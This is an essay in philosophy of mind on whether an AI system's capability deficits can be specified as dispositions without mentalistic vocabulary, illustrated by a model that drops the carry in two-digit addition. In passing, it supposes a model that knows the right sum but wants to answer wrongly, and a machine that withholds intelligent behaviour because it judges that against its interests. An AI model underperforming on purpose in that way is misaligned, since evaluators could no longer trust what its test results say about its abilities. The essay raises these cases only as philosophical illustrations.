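# Can capability deficits in AI systems be specified dispositionally without mentalistic vocabulary?

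## What the question asks

People often describe the defects of an artificial intelligence (AI) system in words that apply primarily to people, saying that it "does not understand", "cannot reason" or has "no grasp" of what it writes. The question is whether one can state such a defect purely as what the system would and would not do under given conditions, without mental words or circularity.

Some defects are easy to specify dispositionally without mentalistic vocabulary. If a string quartet loses its viola player and the other three play a score, the viola part will be missing. Anyone who reads music can list the missing notes bar by bar. The list contains nothing about musicality or feeling, and it remains true while the players are asleep because it describes what would happen if they played.

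Whether AI systems allow the same treatment matters a good deal. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations*, describe capability evaluations as tests of "what AI systems can and cannot do". They note that developers and regulators use the results to decide whether a system is safe to deploy, and that firms use them to judge whether it could take over a task. A claim that a system cannot do something is of little use to any of these groups if nobody can say exactly what it means.

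### Adding two-digit numbers

A small example is enough to define the terms. In this example, a language model (a program that continues text) has to add two whole numbers from 10 to 99. There are 90 × 90 = 8,100 such questions. Current models answer them easily, which is part of why the example is useful, since nobody's view of machine minds depends on whether a model can add.

A *disposition* is a property of a thing that consists in how it would respond under certain conditions, whether or not those conditions ever occur. A glass is fragile even if nothing ever strikes it. Similarly, a model can be disposed to return 85 when given 47 + 38, even if nobody ever types in that sum.

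A *capability* is what a system can do reliably under some suitable conditions. One right answer is not enough, because a program that ignored the question and guessed at random between 20 and 198, the range of possible sums, would still get about 45 of the 8,100 right. A *capability deficit* is the lack of a capability, judged against a stated standard, such as 99 right answers in every 100.

*Mental vocabulary* consists of words that ascribe states of mind, such as "understand", "believe", "want", "try" and "grasp". Suppose a model loses the carry from the units column, so that it answers 75 to 47 + 38. A teacher would say that a pupil who did this does not understand carrying. One could also say that the answer is ten too low whenever the units digits add up to ten or more. This condition holds for 3,645 of the 8,100 sums of two two-digit numbers, so one can use the second description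 to predict a failure rate of 45%, which sums will go wrong, and the wrong answer to each. "Does not understand carrying" doesn't specify any of these, but it may still convey something that the list of wrong answers leaves out, and most of the difficulty is in determining what, if anything, that is.

Identifying a deficit is different from explaining it. Someone with the score and a recording of a string quartet could list the missing notes without knowing why they are missing. The viola player may have left, the viola may have lost its strings, or a microphone may have failed. Someone who says the quartet has lost its viola player is already explaining why the notes are missing.

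The lost carry could likewise have different causes. One model might add column by column and drop the carry, while another might look up its answers in a faulty table. They would have exactly the same deficit on the 8,100 questions, though an engineer would have to repair them differently. Other questions may distinguish them, since the second model's table has no entries for three-digit numbers. A dispositional statement has to identify the deficit, but it need not explain it. Some people who say "it fails because it does not understand" mean to give the cause, and even a perfect list of the failures would not refute that claim.

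### What "cannot" says

Every test has *background conditions*: everything in it except the question itself. For a language model these include the wording around the question (the prompt), the tools, the time and computing budget, and the settings that govern how the program samples its next word. Write $B$ for one full set of such conditions and $\mathcal{B}$ for all the sets that the tester admits. Write $p(S,B)$ for the share of the questions that system $S$ would answer correctly under $B$, and $r$ for the share that counts as reliable. Then

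$$S \text{ can do the task} \iff \text{there is some } B \in \mathcal{B} \text{ with } p(S,B) \ge r$$

$$S \text{ cannot do the task} \iff \text{for every } B \in \mathcal{B},\ p(S,B) < r$$

The second line denies the first but is much harder to establish. Success under one admissible set of conditions is enough to show that a system can do a task. No run of failures entails that it cannot, because that claim covers every admissible set of conditions, including prompts nobody has written yet.

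The denial also applies to "reliably", so a system that cannot add reliably need not reliably get sums wrong. The model that drops the carry is right 55% of the time, so it has the capability if $r$ is 0.5 and lacks it if $r$ is 0.99. Someone worried about a dangerous act would set $r$ far lower than someone who wants a system to do bookkeeping.

The order of the first line is easy to get wrong. The same set of conditions must be used for all the questions. If the tester could choose new conditions for each question, any system that can copy would count as able to add, because the tester could put each answer in the prompt. A model that follows the instruction "always answer 85" gets 47 + 38 and 65 other sums right, but fails the remaining 8,034.

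A prompt that contained the whole table of 8,100 sums would still qualify unless a rule about what belongs in $\mathcal{B}$ excluded it. Tools raise the same problem, because a model with a calculator can be described as the same system under better conditions or as a new system. Carro and colleagues separate a system's identity conditions, such as its architecture, parameters and version, from its "operational context", which includes access, settings, auxiliary tools and computing budget. A speaker who says that a model cannot add must specify which tools are allowed, since "this model cannot add without a calculator" may be true while "this model cannot add, whatever tools it has" is false, and both are reasonable claims to make.

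### Three strengths of the demand

People who ask for a statement free of mental words do not all ask for the same thing.

The weak demand bars mental words applied to the system. It rules out "the model does not know how to carry". It also rules out an innocent-looking condition such as "if the model tries to answer", since trying is as much a state of mind as knowing is. (The standard charge of circularity against behavioural definitions is that conditions of this sort keep creeping back in.)

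The middle demand also bars mental words from the test and its *success condition*, the rule that decides whether a response counts as doing the task. The claim "it cannot write a joke that people find funny" meets the weak demand because it ascribes no state of mind to the model, but it fails the middle one because finding something funny is a state of mind in the readers. A tester can repair the claim by counting a joke as a success when seven out of ten readers press a button marked "funny".

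Carro and colleagues distinguish an evaluation's criteria, such as correctness, fluency and reasoning, from its metrics, the mathematical functions that assign a number to a criterion. They warn that a tester who confuses the two can no longer ask whether the metric was a good choice. "Reasoning" is a mental word on most readings. Replacing it with a score removes the word, but we need a separate argument to show that the score still measures reasoning. Similarly, button presses are easy to count, but the count may not measure whether people found a joke funny, because they also press buttons for unrelated reasons.

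The strong demand also bars any reliance on the understanding of whoever applies the test. The joke test fails because readers have to get the joke before they press anything. Addition passes, or nearly passes, since a short program can compute the sum and compare two strings of digits, although somebody still had to decide whether an answer in words, such as "eighty-five", counts. According to Carro and colleagues, an evaluation needs a human or AI evaluator when its criteria lack a mathematical definition and nobody has annotated the data in advance. But advance annotation still relies on understanding, because whoever wrote the answer key had to understand the questions.

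Taken that far, the strong demand also rules out ordinary dispositional statements. A chemist has to judge whether the sugar has dissolved, but nobody concludes that solubility is a mental property. So the fact that a competent person must apply the test is a poor reason to call a deficit mental. The serious dispute is over the weak and middle demands, which concern words about the system and words in the success condition.

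### Turing's list of disabilities

The demand for exactness began as a reply to people who were sure that machines would never think. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (*Mind*, 1950), Turing worked through a series of objections to the idea that machines can think. The fifth, "Arguments from Various Disabilities", is that machines can do a great deal, but "you will never be able to make one to do X".

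The values of X that Turing collected include being kind, having a sense of humour, telling right from wrong, falling in love, enjoying strawberries and cream, learning from experience, using words properly and doing something really new. A few are openly mental, while "have as much diversity of behaviour as a man" is openly behavioural. "Make some one fall in love with it" refers to another person's mental state but not the machine's, so it meets the weak demand and fails the middle one.

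Turing thought that most of these claims came from hasty generalisation. People had seen thousands of machines, all ugly and built for one narrow purpose, and concluded that machines had to be that way. He asked instead what a given claim would mean in practice. He said that a lack of diversity in behaviour is just a lack of storage capacity; when he wrote, stores of even a thousand digits had until recently been very rare. He recast the claim that a machine cannot be the subject of its own thought as a claim about the subject matter of its operations, and pointed out that a machine could help to write its own programs.

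Turing's "Computing Machinery and Intelligence" answers the claim that "machines cannot make mistakes" with a distinction that matters for any success condition. An error of functioning is a mechanical or electrical fault that makes the machine behave otherwise than its designer intended. An error of conclusion is a false statement in the output, and it can arise only when someone attaches a meaning to the output signals. A model that drops the carry and outputs 75 for 47 + 38 may have no error of functioning. Its output is wrong only when the marks "75" are read as an answer to the sum.

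Turing has a fair case that his translation keeps the original subject when the complaint is about storage capacity. When it is about self-directed thought, an objector who had self-awareness in mind will feel that Turing has changed the topic. Turing more or less expected this, and wrote that the criticisms are often "disguised forms of the argument from consciousness". In his account, an objector who is shown a machine that does X and told how it works finds the method "rather base" and is unmoved. He offers no evidence for this diagnosis of other people's motives beyond his own acquaintance with such arguments. If he is right about a particular speaker, no statement about what the machine would do can capture that speaker's complaint.

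### Von Neumann's challenge

A blunter version of the demand is attributed to John von Neumann, the mathematician and computer pioneer. In *Probability Theory*, the physicist E. T. Jaynes (2003) recalls attending a talk on computers that von Neumann gave in Princeton in 1948. Someone in the audience raised the usual objection that a mere machine cannot really think. Von Neumann answered that if the objector would "tell me precisely what it is that a machine cannot do", he could always make a machine that would do just that. Jaynes's book came out fifty-five years after the talk, so his recollection may not preserve von Neumann's exact words.

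The thought is certainly von Neumann's own, because he argued for it from a theorem in *The General and Logical Theory of Automata*, a lecture he read in Pasadena in September 1948. Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts had studied networks of idealised neurons, each of which fires when enough of its excitatory inputs are active and none of its inhibitory ones are. They showed that such networks can realise any pattern of input and output that can be strictly defined in a finite number of words. Von Neumann concluded that some finite network can do whatever can be put "completely and unambiguously" into words.

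Turing and von Neumann were both answering claims about all possible machines. Building a machine that adds correctly refutes "no machine can add", but it does not refute a claim about one particular system, such as "this model drops the carry".

"Always" is too strong if the objector need only supply a precise success condition. Turing gave a counterexample under an earlier objection in the same paper. The question is whether a computing machine, described in a standard form, will ever answer "Yes" to any question. For every digital computer, even one with unlimited storage, there is some question of this type that it will answer wrongly or not at all, however much time it gets. This is about as clear a deficit as one could find, because its statement contains no mental word and a mathematical proof covers every time budget. Jaynes makes an exception for operations that nobody could complete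 in a finite number of steps, then dismisses worries about undecidability by pointing to the human brain, which does think. That example helps show that a machine could think, but it doesn't help with Turing's question because, as Turing observed, people assert without any sort of proof that the human intellect escapes such limits.

Von Neumann thought the harder problem was the verbal description. One can describe how an organism might sort ordinary triangles from other shapes, but the description becomes longer and less definite as one adds triangles with curved sides, triangles with gaps, and triangles suggested only by shading. Recognizing triangles is also a minute part of seeing that two shapes are alike. He doubted that anyone could describe "visual analogy" precisely in words, and suspected that its simplest definition might be the connection pattern of the visual brain. He did think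 one could always describe any single piece of behaviour, however long the description. By that standard, "drops the carry" and "misses triangles with curved sides" are acceptable specifications. "Cannot reason" looks much more like visual analogy, and the only exact statement of it might be as long and unreadable as the system itself.

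## Defining mental states by behaviour, and the charge of circularity

We can replace "it does not understand carrying" with "its answer is ten too low whenever the units add up to ten or more". The logical behaviourists of the 1930s and 1940s wanted to replace every mental word in this way. They claimed that a sentence about someone's mind means the same as some collection of sentences about what that person's body does or would do. If they had been right, anyone with enough patience could translate any complaint about a machine's lack of understanding into a description of its behaviour.

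### From translation to reduction

Carl Hempel, a philosopher close to the Vienna Circle (a group that tied a sentence's meaning to the observations that would verify it), gave the best-known example in *The Logical Analysis of Psychology* (1935). He listed the observations that would verify the sentence "Paul has a toothache". Paul weeps and makes certain gestures. When asked what is the matter, he utters the words "I have a toothache". A closer look reveals a decayed tooth with exposed pulp. Paul's blood pressure, digestion and reaction speed change in certain ways, and certain processes take place in his central nervous system. Hempel held that the original sentence merely abbreviates test sentences like these.

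Much of this list isn't behaviour in the ordinary sense, since decayed teeth and nerve processes are facts about tissue. The most plainly behavioural item, the answer "I have a toothache", is also the least reliable. Paul will give it only if he speaks the language and is willing to tell the truth, and if he is afraid of dentists he may say "nothing". Hempel considered people who fake an illness and replied that some difference would eventually show up, if only in the nervous system. That may well be true, but in 1935 nobody knew which processes to look for. Hempel later wrote that he had given up on translating psychological statements into physical ones before the English version of the essay came out in 1949. By then he thought that sets of behavioural dispositions partly characterise a mental state without defining it.

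Rudolf Carnap, a leading member of the Circle, had already found a reason why such definitions fail, and it has nothing to do with minds. In *Testability and Meaning* (1936), Carnap considered how one might define "soluble in water". Let $Q_1(x,t)$ mean that someone places $x$ in water at time $t$, $Q_2(x,t)$ that $x$ dissolves at $t$, and $Q_3(x)$ that $x$ is soluble. The obvious definition is that a thing is soluble if it dissolves whenever it is in water:

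$$Q_3(x) \equiv \forall t\,[Q_1(x,t) \supset Q_2(x,t)]$$

By this definition, a wooden match that burnt up completely yesterday without ever touching water is soluble. "The match is placed in water at $t$" is false for every $t$, and in the logic Carnap used, an "if" sentence with a false condition is true. The same problem arises for a language model that its developers delete before anyone asks it to add. "Whenever someone asks it for a sum, it gives the right answer" is true of that model, and so is "whenever someone asks it for a sum, its answer is ten too low".

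Carnap's solution was to give up the definition and introduce the word by a *reduction sentence*, which fixes its use only where the test takes place:

$$\forall x\,\forall t\,[Q_1(x,t) \supset (Q_3(x) \equiv Q_2(x,t))]$$

If anything is put in water, it is soluble if and only if it dissolves. This doesn't determine whether the match was soluble, because it was never put in water. Scientists can settle more cases by adding laws, for example that two bodies of the same substance are either both soluble or both insoluble. Other pieces of wood have failed to dissolve, so by this law the match was insoluble. For the deleted model, one could add the law that exact copies running on the same software have the same dispositions, and test a surviving copy.

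Carnap also allowed a pair of one-sided sentences, with one test for having a property and another for lacking it:

$$Q_1 \supset (Q_2 \supset Q_3) \qquad\qquad Q_4 \supset (Q_5 \supset \neg Q_3)$$

I find it hard to improve on this form for capabilities.

If a tester puts the 8,100 sums to a model under some admissible set of conditions ($Q_1$) and it answers reliably ($Q_2$), then it can add ($Q_3$). "Cannot add" needs a different test condition, such as "testers have tried every admissible set of conditions", which nobody can bring about when the range of admissible sets is open-ended. Carnap called a property testable only if people know how to produce the test condition. His example of an untestable property was a disposition to show a certain symptom during a disease that doctors can recognise but cannot induce. "Cannot add" is also untestable in this sense, though observation can still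 support it.

Anyone who defines a term by two tests is committed to the factual claim that the tests give the same result. Physicists, for example, can measure an electric current by how far it deflects a magnetic needle or by how much silver it deposits from a solution, and if they use both methods, they are committed to the claim that the measurements match. Similarly, a tester who treats sums in digits and sums in words as each sufficient to decide whether a model can add is predicting that no model will pass one test and fail the other.

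A word introduced by reduction sentences cannot always be replaced by the words used to introduce it. Carnap accepted this for psychology as well as physics. He held that psychological terms are reducible to physical ones, but he gave up his earlier claim that sentences containing them must be translatable into physical language. One of the founders of the translation programme had therefore abandoned it twenty years before the objection that people usually credit with ending it.

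A modern reader might say that the match *would not* have dissolved if someone had put it in water. This wording avoids the problem, and the definition of a disposition uses it. The philosopher Peter Geach complained in 1957 that nobody had an adequate logic for such conditionals. Place (1999), in *Ryle's Behaviorism*, thought the situation was no better forty years later, which seems too pessimistic given the systems that Robert Stalnaker and David Lewis had published by 1973. But even with an adequate logic for reasoning with these conditionals, we still need to find out which ones are true of a particular match or model.

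### Ryle's dispositions

Ryle, in *The Concept of Mind* (1949), gave a looser and richer account. Someone who believes that the ice is thin tells others so, objects when they deny it, skates warily, shudders, and dwells in imagination on possible disasters. Some dispositions, such as a smoker's habit, are single-track and show themselves in one kind of act, while beliefs and character traits are "many-track" and show themselves in endless ways that have little in common. Ryle remarked that Jane Austen needed a thousand different situations to show her heroine's particular kind of pride. "Drops the carry" describes a disposition that is close to single-track. If "cannot reason" names the lack of a many-track disposition, no finite list of failed questions will exhaust its meaning, though a list may still be good evidence.

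Philosophers disagree about whether Ryle meant to reduce mental states to behaviour. *Ryle and Behaviorism* (2012), a blog post, contrasts Jason Stanley, who argues that Ryle was a moderate behaviourist, with Julia Tanney, who denies that he was a behaviourist at all. Tanney's Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy article, *Gilbert Ryle*, traces the label to a mistaken belief that he was seeking definitions. The thin-ice passage favours her reading, because "dwells in imagination" would be an obvious mistake in a list meant to exclude mental words. The Philosophers' Magazine likewise describes Ryle as embracing mental terminology and looking for its conceptual connections with behaviour. If this reading is right, the charge of circularity is less serious for him, but he also offers no account of mental states that avoids mental vocabulary.

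Ryle's treatment of attention shows what can go wrong when a mental word is defined as a disposition to perform well. He held that to drive carefully is to be disposed to react appropriately as situations arise. Place, who first criticised this account in 1954, replied that attention doesn't guarantee success. A beginner can attend as closely as possible and still fail for lack of training, and a skilled player who attends to the muscles of his arm instead of the ball will miss it. Driving instructors need to be able to say that a beginner is careful but incapable, and they couldn't if "carefully" just meant "disposed to do well".

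Geach thought that Ryle's explanations were empty too. Ryle said that a glass broke because it was brittle, and Geach compared him to the doctor in Molière who explains that opium puts people to sleep because it has a dormitive power. Place answers that brittleness explains a particular breakage by bringing it under a general pattern, whereas Molière's doctor was supposed to explain the pattern itself. The same distinction applies to deficits. Saying that a model got 47 + 38 wrong because it drops the carry is informative, since it might have failed on that sum for some other reason, but saying that it drops the carry because it lacks the capability to carry only restates the pattern.

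### The circle

The more damaging argument appeared in two 1957 books, Geach's *Mental Acts* and Roderick Chisholm's *Perceiving*. Geach used it against Ryle's example of a gardener who expects rain and so leaves the watering can in the shed and keeps his coat handy. As Place reports, Geach pointed out that calling the man a gardener assumes what he wants. A corrupt servant who hoped to see the garden ruined would behave differently if he expected rain. So would Samuel Johnson, who once stood bareheaded in Uttoxeter market as a penance and might have gone there because he expected a shower.

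Geach stated only half of the circle, the dependence of belief on desire, and others supplied the rest. An umbrella is enough to lay out the whole argument:

1. To define "she believes it is raining" by behaviour, one has to name something that anyone with this belief would do under stated conditions, such as taking an umbrella when she goes out.
2. She will take it only if she wants to stay dry. Someone who enjoys getting wet will leave it behind, whatever she believes about the weather.
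3. So the conditions in the definition of the belief have to mention a desire.
4. To define "she wants to stay dry" by behaviour, one might again say that she would take an umbrella. But she will do so only if she believes that it is raining and that umbrellas keep off the rain.
5. So the conditions in the definition of the desire have to mention beliefs.
6. Putting either definition into the other brings back the word that one set out to define.

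The argument depends mainly on premises 2 and 4. One could challenge them by finding a behaviour that follows from a belief whatever the person wants. Saying "yes" when asked whether it is raining does not qualify, because someone who believes it is raining may want to lie. A better candidate is hard to think of.

The circle also has a practical cost, because the two definitions leave too much open. Write $b$ for the belief, $d$ for the desire and $u$ for taking the umbrella, and read "if" in Carnap's way:

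$$b \equiv (d \supset u) \qquad\qquad d \equiv (b \supset u)$$

When she leaves the umbrella at home, $u$ is false and the equations have two solutions. Either she believes it is raining and doesn't mind getting wet, or she wants to stay dry and doesn't believe it is raining. Her behaviour can't decide between them. (The equations also rule out someone who neither believes it is raining nor minds getting wet. That is absurd, and it comes from the same kind of "if" that made the match soluble.)

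The umbrella argument also applies to machines. If a model answers 75 to 47 + 38, someone might defend it by saying that it would answer correctly if it wanted to. Wanting to answer correctly is presumably being disposed to output whatever it believes to be the right answer, and believing that the answer is 85 is being disposed to output 85 if it wants to answer correctly. The output 75 is then equally consistent with a model that wants to answer correctly but has the wrong sum, which is a deficit in addition, and with one that believes the answer is 85 but wants to answer incorrectly, which is not.

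Nobody makes this charge about a pocket calculator, though. A calculator gives the right answer if its battery is charged, and that condition doesn't mention a state of mind. The definition becomes circular only when there are grounds for including a want or a belief among the conditions of the test. Whether there are such grounds for a particular language model is an empirical question that Geach and Chisholm's argument doesn't settle.

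Hilary Putnam's *Brains and Behavior* (1965) went further and attacked the link between mental states and any behavioural disposition. He imagined "super-spartans", who feel pain but have trained themselves never to wince or cry out, though they will admit to being in pain. His "super-super-spartans" won't even admit it, so they feel terrible pain with no disposition to show it. If such people are possible, no disposition to pain behaviour is necessary for pain. Paralysed people are a less exotic counterexample. Block's *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981) adds that a community of perfect pretenders would show that no such disposition is sufficient either.

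### Accepting the circle, or defining everything at once

One reply is that this kind of circularity is harmless. Place compares belief and desire to voltage and resistance in Ohm's law. Current depends on both, so neither alone predicts it. A current of 2 amperes, for example, fits both 12 volts across 6 ohms and 6 volts across 3 ohms. Nobody concludes from this that voltage and resistance are unscientific or non-dispositional.

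The comparison works as a defence of the view that beliefs and desires are dispositions, but it is less help to someone who wants to state one of them without mentioning the other. In the electrical case, measuring more currents doesn't remove the problem entirely, because all the currents would stay the same if every voltage and resistance doubled. An engineer fixes the scale with a standard resistor whose value is known independently, but there is no obvious standard desire. Asking people what they want requires assuming that they want to answer honestly. In any case, Place's reply leaves mental words in the conditions, so it fails even the weak demand.

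Another method, named after the philosopher Frank Ramsey, defines belief, desire and all the other mental states at once by replacing each mental word with a variable. This removes the mental words, but the definitions must then refer to inner states and their causes as well as behaviour.

### Capacities instead of dispositions

Of the replies, Block's bears most directly on what a system cannot do. He starts from a behaviourist account of intelligence suggested by Turing's test, in which a judge converses by teletype with a person and a machine and tries to tell them apart. Block drops the judge, because a judge may be too easily fooled or too prejudiced against machines, and defines conversational intelligence as a disposition to respond sensibly to any sequence of verbal inputs. He grants for the sake of argument that "sensible" can be defined without circularity, and calls this an enormous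 concession.

The familiar objections only partly succeed against this definition. An intelligent machine might believe that acting intelligently is against its interests and so not be disposed to do it, which means the disposition isn't necessary for intelligence. But it is hard to see how an unintelligent system could pretend perfectly to be intelligent. A person can fake pain without being in pain, whereas anything good enough at faking intelligence would seem to need intelligence to do it.

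Block then replaces "disposition" with "capacity". To a first approximation, a disposition consists of conditionals that link inputs to outputs, and a capacity consists of conditionals that also mention internal states:

$$\text{disposition:}\quad \text{if } i_1 \text{ obtains, the system emits } o_1$$

$$\text{capacity:}\quad \text{if } s_a \text{ and } i_a \text{ obtain, the system emits } o_a$$

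For a person, the internal state $s_a$ would include suitable beliefs and desires and working muscles, while for a machine it might be only that the fuses are intact. Someone who is paralysed or feigning stupidity still has the capacity to reply sensibly. The Geach-Chisholm objection no longer applies, because an unhelpful desire stops people from using a capacity but doesn't destroy it. Block insists that the behaviourist can describe the internal states in physiological or functional terms, so the statement needs no mental words.

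Block goes on to reject the resulting definition, arguing that a machine could have this capacity just by looking up stored replies and that such a machine would not be intelligent. His argument challenges the claim that the capacity is *sufficient* for intelligence. A deficit report infers that a system lacks conversational intelligence because it lacks the capacity, which only requires the capacity to be *necessary*. The paralytics and the super-spartans threatened necessity, but the move to capacities answers them, so Block's argument leaves intact the part of his proposal that matters for deficits.

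It has a gap elsewhere, in the choice of internal states. Write $\mathcal{S}$ for the internal states that the tester admits, and let $p$, $r$ and $\mathcal{B}$ stand as before for the share of right answers, the standard and the admissible background conditions. Then a system $S$ lacks the capacity if and only if

$$\text{for every } s \in \mathcal{S} \text{ and every } B \in \mathcal{B},\quad p(S,s,B) < r$$

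If $\mathcal{S}$ contains only the state the system is actually in, the capacity is just a disposition again, and the paralysed person counts as unable to converse. If $\mathcal{S}$ contains every state the hardware could be in, it includes states with different parameters, so every model can do whatever any other model on the same hardware can do. The useful choices of $\mathcal{S}$ are in between, and they require a distinction between removing an obstacle and building a new system. If changing one of a model's billions of parameters restored the lost carry, it is unclear whether that would be removing an obstacle, like letting a paralysing drug wear off, or building a new system, like teaching a child to add.

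With people, we use mental words to draw this line. We admit states in which the person is awake, willing and paying attention, and exclude those that would take years of schooling to reach. Block likewise tells us to find the physiological description by picking internal states in which the system would believe that acting intelligently was in its interest. The finished statement may mention only physiology, but its writer had to know which physiological states amount to that belief. A critic can fairly say that the mental word has moved from the definition into the instructions for writing it.

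The capacity reply works for the calculator, and for any model whose failures have nothing to do with motives, because a tester can specify "the fuses are intact" or "the parameters loaded without errors" without referring to beliefs or wants. But when a failure might come from something like unwillingness, the tester needs a way to identify the relevant internal states without already knowing which of them are wants.

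### Dispositions without reduction

Some philosophers still treat mental states as dispositions but have given up trying to avoid mental words. Sprigge observed that behaviourists and their opponents can agree that a belief is a disposition and disagree only about whether it shows itself in bodily movements or in private events. Eric Schwitzgebel allows both. In *A Phenomenal, Dispositional Account of Belief* (2002), he proposes that to believe something is to match, closely enough and in the right respects, a *dispositional stereotype*, the cluster of dispositions that people ordinarily associate with that belief. Someone who believes there is beer in the fridge is disposed to say so, to go to the fridge when he wants a beer, to feel surprised if he finds none, and to conclude that he needn't go to the shop.

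The stereotype explicitly includes wants, feelings and inferences, so the circularity charge doesn't apply to it. Schwitzgebel also allows a person to depart from it when something excuses the departure, as fear of ridicule may excuse silence. When a person matches the stereotype only in part, Schwitzgebel thinks there may be no correct yes-or-no answer to whether they believe the thing, and that the best one can do is describe which dispositions they have and which they lack.

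A model might recite the rule for carrying whenever asked and correct a dropped carry in somebody else's work, yet still answer 75 to 47 + 38. A behaviourist of Hempel's kind needs a definition that settles whether the model believes that one should carry the ten. On Schwitzgebel's approach, one can leave that question unanswered and describe the model's dispositional profile instead. The behavioural part of that profile contains no mental words, but the profile also includes feelings, and whether a model has any disposition to feel surprised is at least as hard to establish as whether it believes anything.

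## Describing a deficit as an unfilled role

Frank Ramsey proposed replacing the new terms of a scientific theory with variables. The philosopher David Lewis turned this into a way of defining belief and desire together, which avoids the circularity of defining each in terms of the other. Lewis (1972) explains the method with a murder story in *Psychophysical and Theoretical Identifications*.

A detective in the drawing room of a country house is explaining the death of Mr Body. He says that three people, X, Y and Z, conspired to kill him. X was Body's partner in the gold fields of Uganda seventeen years ago. On Tuesday night at 11:17 Y went to the attic and set a time bomb, and seventeen minutes later X met Z in the billiard room and gave him the lead pipe. The detective never explains who X, Y and Z are, but his listeners can follow him, because each letter stands for whoever did what the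 story says. Lewis turns this into a general method:

1. Write the theory as one long sentence, $T[t_1,\dots,t_n]$, where $t_1$ to $t_n$ are the terms it introduces (here X, Y and Z). The audience must already understand every other word.
2. Replace each new term with a variable. This gives $T[x_1,\dots,x_n]$, a form with blanks that any three people either satisfy or don't.
3. Put "there are" in front. The result, $\exists x_1\dots\exists x_n\,T[x_1,\dots,x_n]$, is the theory's *Ramsey sentence*. It says that some three people did all these things.
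4. Define the new terms together, as the members of the one group that satisfies the form:

$$\langle t_1,\dots,t_n\rangle = \text{the only } \langle x_1,\dots,x_n\rangle \text{ such that } T[x_1,\dots,x_n]$$

If the listeners learn that the story is true of Plum, Peacock and Mustard, and of no other trio, they have to conclude that X is Plum. If it is true of two trios or of none, the letters name nothing, just as "the moon of Mars" names nothing because Mars has two moons, and "the moon of Venus" names nothing because Venus has none.

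Defining X as "the man who gave Z the pipe" and Z as "the man to whom X gave the pipe" would be circular. Lewis's definitions avoid this because the right-hand side uses variables in place of the new terms, and the variables all have to be filled at once.

Lewis treats everyday psychology as the theory. It consists of platitudes about how stimuli, mental states and actions cause one another, and its new terms are words such as "belief" and "pain". A mental state is then whatever occupies a certain *functional role*, a pattern of causes and effects within a system. Lewis admits that nobody introduced these words as parts of a theory. His working hypothesis, which he says he has not tested, is that they mean what they would have meant if somebody had. Describing a deficit does not require this hypothesis, because a role can be worth describing even if it does not capture what people mean by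 a mental word.

### An adding machine with a missing state

Suppose a teacher explains how a pupil adds two-digit numbers, using three mental words:

1. Units digits that add up to ten or more cause the pupil to *notice* an overflow.
2. Noticing an overflow causes the pupil to write only the last digit of the units sum.
3. Noticing an overflow causes the pupil to *remember* a one.
4. Remembering a one causes the pupil, on reaching the tens column, to *intend* a higher figure.
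5. Intending a higher figure causes the pupil to write one more than the tens digits add up to.
6. Intending a higher figure stops the pupil from remembering the one.

Remembering and intending are each partly defined by their effect on the other. According to the Ramsey sentence, there are three states with these causes and effects. Units digits that add up to ten or more cause the first state, which makes the system write only the last digit of their sum and causes the second. At the tens column, the second state causes the third, which raises the tens figure by one and ends the second. To remember a one is to be in the second state.

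A machine with three switches could satisfy this description. To add 47 and 38, the machine first adds the units. They total 15, so the first switch comes on. The machine writes 5 and turns on the second switch, which turns on the third at the tens column. The machine then writes 8 and resets the second switch.

If an engineer removes the second switch, the machine still writes 5, but the third switch stays off, so the machine writes 7 and the answer is 75. This is the dropped carry again, and we would naturally say that the machine no longer remembers the one. But on a strict reading, no three states satisfy the description any more, so none of the three words applies. On that reading, the machine doesn't notice the overflow either, even though it still writes 5 instead of 15.

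Lewis accepts that mental terms "stand or fall together" in this way. He says that if it were essential to everyday psychology that nobody can believe they are in pain without being in pain, then a person who had the belief without the pain would be in no mental state whatever. (Lewis doesn't commit himself to the premise.) Terms that stand or fall together are no use for reporting deficits, because any deficit would have to be reported as the absence of every mental state.

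Lewis avoids the problem by allowing for small errors. Suppose the detective should have said that Y went to the attic at 11:37. The story as he told it is true of nobody, but we wouldn't conclude that X doesn't exist. Lewis says that the terms then name the members of the nearest realisation, provided it is near enough and nearer than any other. He suggests having the theory claim only that most of the platitudes are true, whichever they are, so that a few false ones do no harm. His earlier paper, *How to Define Theoretical Terms* (1970), suggests looking for a slightly weaker theory that the near-realisation fully satisfies.

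Neither suggestion quite fits a missing part. In the murder story, all three people exist and one detail is wrong. In the damaged machine, three of the six clauses mention the second state and all three fail, so at most half of the theory holds. If one drops those clauses, any state could fill the second place, and all the resulting trios are equally near. Under Lewis's rule for ties, the terms then name nothing.

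A small change to the rule fixes this. All the tied trios have the same first and third members, so "notice" and "intend" can keep their meanings while "remember" names nothing. Write $T^-$ for clauses 1, 2 and 5, which don't mention the second state. The deficit is then

$$\exists x_1 \exists x_3\,\big(T^-[x_1,x_3]\ \wedge\ \neg\exists x_2\,T[x_1,x_2,x_3]\big)$$

In words, two states fill the first and third roles, and no state fills the second. The requirement that two roles be filled is needed because a stone also has nothing in the second role, and nobody would say that a stone drops the carry. The third switch still counts as filling its role because it would raise the tens figure if someone turned it on by hand.

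The same question comes up with the string quartet. People say that the quartet has lost its viola player because the other three parts sound as written, even though, strictly speaking, three players aren't a quartet and so none of them is its second violin. If only the cellist turned up, people would say that the quartet hadn't come. With two players they might say either, and Lewis's "near enough" is vague in the same way.

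### Breaking a capacity into simpler ones

Everyday platitudes contain very little about how anything adds, let alone plans a journey, so engineers identify the roles of parts by starting with something the whole system can do and asking which simpler capacities would produce it. Cummins (1975), in *Functional Analysis*, compares this to an assembly line, which can make a product because each station can do one task and the tasks happen in the right order. He defines a part's function relative to an analysis of what the whole system can do. The function of a part $x$ in a system $s$ is to do $\phi$ if $x$ can do $\phi$ in $s$ and the analysis explains the capacity of $s$ partly by this fact.

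Cummins deliberately makes functions relative to an analysis. We say that the heart functions as a pump because pumping helps to explain how blood carries food and oxygen around the body. The heart's throb also adds to the noise of the circulation, but an analysis of that noise would hardly be worth giving. For Cummins, an analysis is more informative when the simpler capacities are much less sophisticated than the one they explain, when they differ from it in kind, and when more of the explanation depends on how they are organised. The analysis into three switches does well by these criteria, since no switch can add. An analysis that explains a model's inability to reason by its lack of deduction and induction does badly, because those are just kinds of reasoning.

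Some deficits are not caused by a missing part. Cummins points out that a general law can explain certain dispositions directly, as Archimedes' principle explains why some objects rise in water. A stone sinks because it is denser than water, not because one of its components is broken. A model might similarly fail at long sums because it is too small overall.

A part can also be missing without any deficit. Cummins gives the example of his left kidney, which has the function of removing waste from his blood, although the right one would normally be enough. Artificial pumps can likewise keep blood moving when the heart does not. So reporting a deficit requires the stronger claim that nothing fills the role, not just that the usual part is missing.

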